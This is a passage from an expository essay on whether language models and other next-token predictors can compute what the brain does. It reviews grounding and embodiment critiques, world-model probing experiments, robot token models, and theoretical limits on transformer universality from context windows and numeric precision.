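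Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply, and say that the gamble doesn't generalize because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on that lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. Human life clearly has some patterns, such as grammar, habits and the way objects fall.

### Three objections to simulating the brain

Deutsch's principle says that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why this doesn't refute their view. One is that the principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics offers only very incomplete models of nature. This is a fair reason not to treat the principle as proved, but it isn't evidence that the brain is an exception. The finite table also supports a yes to the existence question without relying on the principle.

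They also object that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate the brain. But they grant that the brain's behavior would be computable if somebody had these, so a program that captures the brain could still exist.

Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through an open world, and could not predict what that world will do next. This is true, but a person can't predict that either. To compute what a brain computes, a program has to respond to events as the person would, and it can take those events as input when they happen.

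### Whether the argument would also rule out human learning

A person also learns from a limited sample of the past and then has to act in situations that differ from it. Landgrebe and Smith say that people can do this in a non-ergodic world, and they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation. So a physical system can do it, and on their account that system would be computable if we knew its equations and state. Non-ergodicity therefore doesn't prevent a program from doing the same.

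They could reply that the brain does not learn by minimizing average error, or that evolution has given it abilities that no training data contain. Either may be true and would be a reason to doubt current training methods, but neither would show that no method can succeed.

Training also doesn't seem to need the brain's equations. Nobody had equations for English when developers began to train language models, yet Landgrebe and Smith describe these models as computable partial models that get syntax mostly right. The network that imitated a single pyramidal cell also learned to do so without the equations behind the simulation. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training can't produce a model of the *whole* system either. That objection rests on a limit to learning from examples rather than on the missing equations.

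Some proponents of this view make the testable prediction that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false, because almost any long prompt contains sequences that were not in the model's training data, and models often answer such prompts well. The prediction is more plausible for situations that differ in kind from anything in the training data, but then it needs some measure of how different they have to be.

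Landgrebe and Smith's argument is strongest on training. The data people can collect may leave out much of what a brain has to deal with, and a model with a low average error can still fail in rare situations that matter. They think this is especially true of practical skills that people use unconsciously, and they believe nobody could ever provide suitable training data for those skills.

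## The view that text without a body is not enough

Some critics make a more specific complaint about training data than Landgrebe and Smith do. They accept that a machine could do what a brain does but think it can't learn to do so by reading, because text leaves out the things that words stand for. On this view, a reader without a body lacks grounding, the connection between symbols and things that people make by perceiving and acting.

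### Symbols defined by other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words to look up. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a *first* language this way, and that a program which only handles symbols is in the same position, because its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

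Harnad also proposed a solution, in which a learner first sorts what it senses into categories and names them. It does this by finding the features that distinguish one category from another, such as horses from mules. The learner can then understand new words defined using those names. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and has heard that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. So only a basic set of words has to be connected directly to what the learner senses, and the other words inherit their grounding from these. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the basic categories.

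The 1990 argument concerned programs that follow explicit rules for symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that this makes it narrower than Searle's argument against machine understanding, which also covers neural networks. Harnad has since extended his argument to language models. In *Language writ large*, he writes that they "completely lack" this grounding, and suggests that they do so well because of constraints in human language that appear at a very large scale. On his account, a model that has only read text has no grounded words, so its word for zebra cannot inherit grounding from other words.

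### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) illustrate the same problem with a story in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but after listening for long enough, it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

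The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar-looking messages with praise, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because that would require knowing about sticks and bears rather than messages.

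Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, the intentions that speakers can use them to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intention. Text contains expressions but no intentions, so they argue that no amount of text can teach the relation. They compare this to training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one. They also imagine a model trained on many texts and photographs, with nothing linking the two, that has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are ridiculous, but say that is the point, because the training data lack what the tests require.

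One of their answers to critics is weaker. They say an octopus that hasn't learned meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people constantly have new things to talk about. But a predictor can generalize instead of memorizing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition also works for sums it has never read.

The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model. It overhears two people chatting, whereas a model is trained on what millions of people have written about bears, sticks, ropes and what happened when they tried to build things. Bender and Koller reply that the amount doesn't matter because all of it is still only text.

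### Work that the body does

*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes embodied cognition as research that treats the body, the environment and the situation as critical parts of cognition. It lists three influences on people's concepts: the situation (such as which way someone's head is turned), the body (such as being left-handed) and regularities in the environment (such as gravity pulling downwards). Some researchers go further and say that the body and its surroundings do part of the thinking.

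Catching a high ball shows how this could work. A fielder could try to calculate where the ball will land from its speed and direction. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described an easier way. Suppose the ball approaches with horizontal speed v, and ignore air resistance and the fielder's height. For a fielder who is standing exactly where the ball will land, the angle α at which they look up at it satisfies

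tan α = (g / 2v) × t

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the hit. So tan α rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. The fielder can simply run backwards or forwards until the rise is steady, without ever working out the landing point.

If the body and its surroundings handle part of a task, the brain has less to compute, and a rule like the fielder's is easy to program. But the rule needs a moving image of the ball as input, and people who write about catching a ball hardly ever record the angle at which they saw it. Embodied cognition is therefore a better reason to doubt that text is enough training data than to doubt that a program could compute what the brain does.

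### How much a child sees

The computer scientist Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) quantifies what text leaves out by comparing a four-year-old with a large language model. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. The model was trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each.

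- Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- Model: 3 × 10¹³ × 3 = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The arithmetic is right. A person reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the model's text, as claimed. By this count, the child has taken in about 28 percent more data than the model.

The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre. An earlier version of the argument, recorded in Le's blog post *Model Distillation* (2025), used 10 bytes per second per fibre and a smaller amount of text, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data. The newer rate is more plausible. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second. For two eyes this is 2.5 million bytes per second, close to LeCun's 2 million.

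However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, while a page of text repeats itself far less. Le records LeCun's answer that redundancy is exactly what a system needs to learn by predicting. That may be true, but counting bytes doesn't support this claim about which data are useful.

Video is also easy to collect. LeCun points out that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes. His own group trained its V-JEPA 2 system on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what the four-year-old has seen. Yet in the same lecture he says that no robot comes close to a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table without being taught. If that much video doesn't produce a child's abilities, the amount of data can't be the main difference. How the system learns, or what it can do while it learns, must matter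 more.

Blind children learn to talk and reason with almost none of these 10¹⁴ bytes, which is another difficulty for the argument. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers that for them "it's touch". His arithmetic counts only data from the optic nerves, so it doesn't show whether touch supplies a comparable amount.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that models receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more language than children do. Frank's possible explanations for how children manage with so little include grounding, the concepts they already have, and their conversations with adults. Some evidence suggests that pairing words with sights helps. Scientific American reports that a simple model learned to match words to images from just 61 hours of video and sound.

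### Impossible, or just too hard

These arguments make two different claims. Bender and Koller say that learning meaning from text is impossible in principle, and Harnad's dictionary argument makes the same kind of claim. LeCun's argument from data is that, in practice, text carries too little information about the physical world for a system to learn how that world works. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds both claims in Bender and Koller's paper and classifies LeCun's argument, like many others, as one about what models can learn.

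Neither claim implies that the brain's function is uncomputable. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with pictures or with records of how conversations turned out. Harnad thinks a robot that could do and say everything a person can, for a lifetime, would be grounded.

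The claim that a system can't, even in principle, learn meaning from text alone is difficult to test, because someone who holds it can accept any output without giving it up. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because that reply is always available, the claim is about what the word "meaning" covers.

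They also claim that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test. This claim about outputs is the one that matters for what a predictor can compute, and experiments can check it.

### Three plus five

Bender and Koller tried one such test on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, by prompting it with the phrase "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it produced seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

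This was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had reported in May that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, and about 80 percent of three-digit ones, when the prompt included some worked examples. GPT-3 had only learned to predict text.

Guerzhoy offers two explanations. GPT-2 may have been too small, or something like a model of the world may be learnable from text alone. Both could be true, since learning such a model may require a larger network.

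The original argument has a possible defence. Critics told Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should output for a given input, so a model could learn from them what programs do. Bender and Koller agreed, but said the developer would have to equip the model to recognize and interpret the tests. Text about arithmetic is similar, because "3 + 5 = 8" states both a problem and its answer. But GPT-3 learned to use sums by predicting the next token, without anyone having equipped it to interpret them.

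Ordinary text has many passages that work the same way. Recipes come with comments on how the dish turned out, and repair manuals list faults with their causes. Very little of what people write is pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, so their argument may be sound for the octopus but have little bearing on real training data.

### Boards, maps and orbits

Arithmetic is an unusual case because numbers aren't physical things, so researchers have tested whether a network can work out the state of something its training text never shows.

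In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's discs. Each move was a token, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 percent.

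A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello could have relied on shortcuts. To check, researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent when it read an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activity so that it recorded a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that could never arise in a real game. So the network was using its record of the board to predict moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this record was simpler than it had seemed. The network marks each disc as belonging to the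 player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

The Othello network is good evidence against the idea that text can't teach a model about anything outside it. However, the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, while most text doesn't completely determine what it describes. The network also couldn't identify a real Othello disc, because it learned how the squares relate to one another and to the moves, but not what any of them looks like.

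Results are less encouraging for larger worlds. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models chose legal turns almost every time and usually reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from one model's directions, it contained physically impossible streets, some of them crossing over others. Such errors mattered when the models had to change route. When the researchers forced detours at about 1 percent of turns, one model's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds. A taxi driver can usually get around a closed street, even though people's mental maps are distorted too.

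Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with planets. Their transformer learned to predict orbits very accurately. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model a little further to output forces, then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They got a nonsensical law, and a different one for each set of solar systems they tried. The model had apparently learned separate rules of thumb that predicted orbits without any single law behind them. Kepler could also predict orbits before Newton explained them, but he couldn't have used his rules to work out the path of a cannonball.

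These studies show that a network can predict the next token almost perfectly whether its inner model is accurate or incoherent. The training data seem to make much of the difference. Random Othello games include a wide range of positions, whereas the shortest routes between two places leave most wrong turns unexplored. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on random walks through the city handled detours better. This fits the embodied view in one respect, because an animal that explores also takes wrong turns and sees where they lead, although the random walks were still only text.

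### Words for smells and movements

Researchers can also look for a gap by testing the concepts for which a body should matter most. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if grounded and ungrounded models show no measurable differences, there is little reason to say that grounding matters.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is, didn't mention the senses. Others asked, for example, how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

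The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. They made 72 comparisons, using four models and several rating scales in each group.

| Type of question | Comparisons | Model matched human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on senses and movement. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had learned from images as well as text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reported in an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, that the correlation with human ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the words in the same order as people did. GPT-4 generally improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related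 to vision.

That suggests images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI hasn't published. Gemini had also learned from images, yet it didn't match human agreement on any of the sensory scales.

Later work suggests that part of the gap has little to do with missing senses. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) describes giving GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of English words. The researchers then compared how similar each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's. The correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on the English test words. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 on English words, so the model hadn't just memorized a list. A model trained only on sensory ratings also improved somewhat on movement.

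That model had no body and was only trained to predict more numbers. The numbers came from people with bodies, so the model could be said to have relied on their experience, but the same is true of any model trained on human text. The question is how much of that experience a reader can recover from the text. The method also has clear limits. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of knowledge in the form of questions and answers, its ratings hardly improved.

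*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a larger difference when models answer more freely. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for an abstract concept. People often mention feelings, social situations and things they can sense. None of the 21 models tested correlated above 0.37 with the human answers, while people's answers correlated above 0.9 with each other. The models did better when asked directly for ratings, and the study found features inside Google's Gemma models that track these kinds of experience. The models seem to have some of the relevant knowledge but not to use it as people do. The study tested leading commercial models, which usually train on images too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from text alone.

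### Colour without sight

People blind from birth learn about colour mostly from what others say, which makes them a natural comparison for a model trained only on text. The philosopher John Locke thought they could learn isolated facts about colour but not understand it.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found almost the reverse. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and they made similar predictions about invented objects. Blind people apparently learn more from conversation about how colour works than about which colour goes with which object.

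Text also preserves some of the relations between colours. *The Grounding Gap* cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which language models trained only on text recovered some of the similarities and differences people perceive between colours.

These results show that a person can reason well about a sense they lack, but blind people still touch, hear and move, so the results don't show that someone could reason well with no senses at all. In Harnad's terms, blind people's colour words can inherit grounding from the many other words they have grounded. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) similarly treats language and bodily experience as joint sources of human concepts. No human has ever learned from text alone, so studying people can't settle whether text is enough.

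### Tokens for pictures, sounds and movements

All of this concerns what a model learns from, and by definition a next-token predictor doesn't have to learn from text. Researchers have built predictors with the same basic design for other kinds of data. OpenAI's DALL·E, from 2021, divided a picture into a 32 by 32 grid of patches and replaced each patch with one of 8,192 possible tokens. Given a caption, it predicted these tokens one at a time. AudioLM, which Google researchers described in 2022, predicted tokens that represented sound and could continue a few seconds of speech in the same voice.

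Movements can also be represented as tokens. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer, called Gato, on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could chat, caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its output tokens stood for words, button presses or joint movements, depending on the task.

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of a robot at work. At each step, the model receives a camera image and an instruction, and writes eight whole numbers. These set how far the robot arm moves and turns, how far its gripper opens, and whether it stops. Each movement has 256 possible values, so if the arm can move up to 10 centimetres either way in a step, neighbouring values are about 0.8 millimetres apart. The robot then moves, the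 camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time in situations that were not in its robot training, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model without the web training. When somebody asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. It hadn't learned what "extinct" means from the robot recordings, so it must have combined knowledge from the web with its control of the arm. But it didn't learn any new movements from the web, and only found new uses for the ones in its robot data. That supports one of the embodied critics' points, that reading about a skill isn't enough to acquire it.

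These systems show that the objection applies to training on text alone, not to next-token prediction. The octopus would have a much better chance of learning what the words mean if the cable also carried video from the islands and let it control a pair of hands.

LeCun thinks token prediction works badly for the physical world. In LeCun and Manyika, he explains that a model can give a probability to every possible next word, because there are finitely many, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Training a model to predict every detail also wastes effort on things no one could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

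The point about probabilities is too strong if it means that a token predictor can't represent them. A DALL·E picture has 1,024 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, so there are 8,192¹⁰²⁴ possible pictures, or about 10⁴⁰⁰⁷. That is too many to list a probability for each, but the model doesn't have to, because it predicts one token at a time and needs only 8,192 probabilities at each step. The same holds for video, which needs more tokens.

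The point about wasted effort is more serious, but it concerns how efficiently a system learns. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, turns a scene into a summary that leaves out unpredictable details, then predicts the next summary. This is still prediction. If JEPA learns to control robots with far less data than token predictors need, LeCun will be right about the best way to train robots, but some token predictor could still compute the same movements.

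### A body to look after

Many defenders of embodied cognition think that adding cameras and motors to a language model does not solve the problem. In blog posts collected under the title *Propositionality*, Harnad argues that nobody can ground a language model from the top down, by connecting words it has already learned to sensory input. A two-year-old works from the bottom up, learning to tell things apart by seeing and handling them before learning their names. In one demonstration, a robot used an OpenAI model to talk about objects and pick them up. Harnad calls this a toy, but he would consider such a robot grounded if it could do the same with anything it can talk about.

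That standard depends on what the robot can do, so it doesn't exclude a robot run by a token predictor. Harnad thinks that starting from a language model will never lead to a robot that meets it. RT-2 is some evidence against this, since its web training made it better at handling objects, but it is far from meeting his standard.

There is better evidence that acting matters in learning. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten walked around, pulling the other along in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to avoid a steep drop and to put out their paws as a surface came near, but the kittens that rode did so only after they had spent some time moving freely in the light. Bender and Koller cite a similar finding about babies from English-speaking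 homes, who learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not when they watched Mandarin television.

In both experiments, the passive learners had working senses but no control over what happened next. A model trained on recorded video is in the same position as the kitten in the gondola. The experiments don't show that every learner needs to act, since language models have learned grammar by passive reading, which babies apparently can't do. A predictor can also learn by acting if its developers use reinforcement learning with a real or simulated robot.

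Others argue that the body matters because an animal has to keep it alive. Food is important to a cat because the cat will starve without it, while a robot loses nothing by dropping a cup. Seth similarly suggests that minds may depend on being a living system. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes building robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that they have to protect, so that events around them can be good or bad for them.

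A brain learns about the state of its body through signals, such as those for hunger, temperature and pain. A predictor would have to handle these signals as part of its sensory input, and tokens can represent them as well as they represent a camera image. A predictor could therefore respond to falling blood sugar by looking for food, as a person would. But almost no existing training data records such signals alongside what the person was seeing and doing, and collecting them for a whole childhood would be much harder than downloading more video.

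## Whether the universality proofs hold for a real model

The proof that Llama 4 is universal requires a string of tokens that can grow without limit. A model in ordinary use has a fixed context window and stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, so most of the published proofs don't show whether such a model is universal.

### One model or a family of models

Cui and colleagues sort the proofs by what has to change as the input gets longer. In many of them, the window must hold the whole input and everything the model has written so far, so a longer calculation needs a longer window. Many also need finer precision. Distinguishing a million positions takes about 20 binary digits, and distinguishing a billion takes about 30. The network that handles a billion tokens is therefore different from the one that handles a million, and such a proof describes a family of models, with a suitable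 one for each length. Every proof of this kind in their survey lets the window grow, and only two keep the precision fixed.

They compare this with an older result about circuits. In 1972 Savage showed that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in T steps, then for each input length there is a circuit of at most about T² gates that solves it. This doesn't make any single circuit universal, since a circuit for adding eight-digit numbers has no wires for a ninth digit.

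Cui and colleagues describe one model as people actually run it by defining a fixed system, which consists of the model, the decoding rule and a context manager. The context manager determines which tokens go into the window at each step and what happens to text that doesn't fit. A fixed system is universal only if these same three parts can handle inputs of every length.

Their paper grew out of a blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), which treats the window differently. Akhlaghpour first argued that a transformer can't be universal because its window is finite, then withdrew the argument. The weights set no maximum length, so the same network can process a sequence of any length, though perhaps badly. Akhlaghpour also regards precision as a choice about how to run the network, like moving a program to a computer with more memory. Even so, after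 reviewing sixteen papers, Akhlaghpour concluded in October 2024 that nobody had shown an unmodified transformer to be universal.

We usually judge computers the way Akhlaghpour suggests. A laptop has finite memory too, but we call it universal because we could add memory without redesigning the processor. A language model passes the equivalent test if we can give it more memory without changing anything else.

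A universality proof can also require the vocabulary to grow. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked when a network that has learned from short calculations will also get longer ones right. With a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, their theory guarantees this only for problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. They recover universality by labelling each square of the Turing machine's tape with its own token. A longer tape then needs a larger vocabulary. The gpt-oss models have 201,088 tokens, so they could label at most that many squares.

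### What happens when the window is full

Many products, including coding assistants such as Claude Code, can have the model replace older text with a short summary when the window is full. Everything the model retains from the earlier text must then fit in the window. For gpt-oss, a window of 131,072 tokens can hold about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed system of this kind is no more powerful than a Turing machine with a fixed amount of memory, which is a finite automaton.

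For example, the model can't in general check an addition when the input gives two binary numbers and then their supposed sum. Suppose the first number has up to 3 million digits. There are 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such numbers but only about 2²³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, so at least two of the numbers leave the model with the same window. If the rest of the input is also the same, the model must give the same verdict for both, even when the sum is correct for only one of them. The difficulty is memory rather than arithmetic. If the digits arrived column by column, starting with the ones, the model would only have to remember the carry.

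A fixed memory is enough for many tasks if the model's summaries of its progress keep the information it needs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* describes small transformers that learned to solve Sudokus by systematic trial and error. Those that periodically summarised their progress reliably solved very hard puzzles. Networks of the same size that kept the whole record failed once the record got too long.

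The same paper proves that transformers with summaries can simulate Turing machines. This is consistent with the result about finite automata because the proof allows longer summaries, a longer window and a slightly larger network when the calculation needs more memory, while Cui and colleagues hold all of these fixed.

When the window is full, the system can also keep the rest of the text in a queue, as in the loop that runs a Lag system. If the queue stays the same length, the memory is proportional to the length of the input. The system can then check the sum of two 3-million-digit numbers, because every digit passes through the window again. But with a ten-word question it has only about ten words of working memory, unless somebody pads the question with blanks.

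For universality, either the queue must be able to grow or the model must read from and write to a memory outside the window.

| Treatment of text that doesn't fit | Memory | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises it | Fixed | At most a finite automaton |
| It waits in a queue of constant length | Proportional to the input | A Turing machine with that much memory |
| It waits in a queue that can grow | Unlimited | Universal |
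| The model reads and writes an outside memory | Unlimited | Universal |

The power of the whole system therefore depends heavily on the context manager, which most of the proofs ignore. If the manager can run Python programs, the system is universal with any model, even one that only passes the user's program along, because Python is already universal. Cui and colleagues exclude such cases by analysing only simple managers, which can store text and shift the window along it but can't run general algorithms.

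A chatbot with a Python tool can run any program, within the limits of its hardware. This doesn't show what the predictor itself can compute, just as getting the right answer from a calculator doesn't show that a person can do long division.

### What fixed precision rules out

Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer with fixed precision isn't universal, even when no fixed context window limits the length of its input.

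The network needs information about each token's position. Many models encode positions with sines and cosines, which eventually repeat once a computer rounds them to a fixed number of digits. Tokens that are far apart can then have the same position encoding. Old processors with 16-bit addresses had a similar limit, since they could directly reach only 65,536 bytes even if more memory was installed.

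The other reason is that attention combines information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. If the network spreads its attention over enough tokens, the weights become too small to store. In float16, a common 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the network spreads its attention evenly over more than about 33 million tokens, every weight rounds to zero.

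A fixed-precision network fails on very long sums such as 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1. Each extra 1 changes the answer, but beyond some length the network can no longer track how many there are. The proof covers every task in which repeating one part of the input a different number of times always gives a different answer.

How long the input must be before rounding breaks the network depends on the number format and the network's design. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, is less precise than float16 but can store numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives a design that still works when rounded to bfloat16 for inputs of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, far more than the 30 trillion (3 × 10¹³) training tokens in LeCun's example. Rounding can break some older designs at short lengths even with 32 bits.

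This design still needs a family of networks, with larger ones for longer calculations, but their size grows slowly. The number of weights grows at most with the cube of the logarithm of the memory needed. Going from a million squares of tape to a trillion doubles the logarithm, so it multiplies that bound by eight. The Sudoku experiments are consistent with this, since larger networks did better on long records, while moving from 16 to 32 bits of precision made almost no difference. That is only one task, but it suggests that precision isn't what limits models at the lengths people use.

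### One token among many

Unlimited precision would stop the rounding, but one token could still get lost among many others. Qiao and colleagues prove that if one token changes anywhere before the last position, the network's output scores change by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where n is the length of the input, L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the network.

The formula follows from the weighted averages. In a network with one layer, a single token has a share of roughly 1/n in the average at the last position. In a second layer, the changed token also has an indirect effect through all the tokens after it. The token at position j has changed by about 1/j, and averaging these changes gives

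(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n ≈ (ln n) / n

Each additional layer adds another factor of ln n. Going from a thousand tokens to a million makes the limit for a two-layer network 500 times smaller. Qiao and colleagues also construct networks that come within a constant factor of the limit, so nobody can improve the formula much.

This matters when the answer depends on one token, such as a single minus sign in a long sum. If the model must score the correct next token above every other token by some fixed margin, it will fail once the input is long enough.

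Greedy decoding needs no margin, because it picks the highest-scoring token however small its lead. For that case, Qiao and colleagues prove a weaker result. If training leaves some continuous randomness in the weights, and there are few enough acceptable ways to write out the calculation, the chance of getting a network that works at every length is zero. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision can be universal without these assumptions.

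*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that some transformers are universal if they mark positions by how far apart tokens are. The two results can both be true because the network in this proof needs more precision the longer it runs, so its margins can shrink without reaching zero. The network is also extremely slow, because the number of tokens it writes grows exponentially with the number of steps it simulates.

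The formula has little bearing on the inputs that models receive today. For the 36 layers of the larger gpt-oss model and a full context window, (ln n)³⁵ / n is more than 10³². It falls below 1 only once the input reaches about 10⁷⁹ tokens, though the unknown constant C could make that length longer or shorter. The theorem shows that one fixed transformer can't meet the standard at every length, but it doesn't predict an error in a hundred-page report.

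### Giving the model a notebook

Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent can be universal even if its transformers have fixed precision. Their agent keeps its work in an external memory. In each cycle, one transformer call selects the next step, a simple tool fetches the relevant text, a second transformer call carries out the step, and another tool writes the result back to memory. The two transformers can be the same model with different instructions. If a Turing machine takes 1,000 steps, the agent needs at most 1,001 cycles.

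On the expression 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, for example, the model first selects the minus sign. The tool fetches 5 − 1, the model outputs 4, and the memory now contains 2 + 2 × 4 + 3. The model then does the multiplication and the two additions in the same way, until only 13 is left. Neither tool does any arithmetic, so this differs from the Python case.

Qiao and colleagues tried this on 1,300 expressions with 1 to 30 operations. They compared the agent with the same model answering in a single request, where it could write out its reasoning but not use tools. At 30 operations, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. Across all expressions, GLM-4.5-Air made 341 mathematical errors in single requests and 126 as an agent, but its failures to finish or to follow the required format rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, agents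 sometimes did no better or even did worse.

An expression with 30 operations fits easily into any modern context window, so these models were far from the limits in the theorems. The experiment is better evidence that models make fewer mistakes when they take one small step at a time.

### Window length as memory

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves the most exact result about context windows. Let s(n) be an amount of memory that depends on the input length n and is at least n. A transformer of constant size with a context window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n).

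In the easy half of the proof, a Turing machine simulates the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens, computing the next token, erasing the oldest and repeating. In the other half, Li and Wang make a transformer simulate a Turing machine by using the window as a queue that holds the machine's tape. At each step, the network reads the oldest and newest tokens in the window, looks up the matching rule and writes the next token, which a single layer with one attention head can do.

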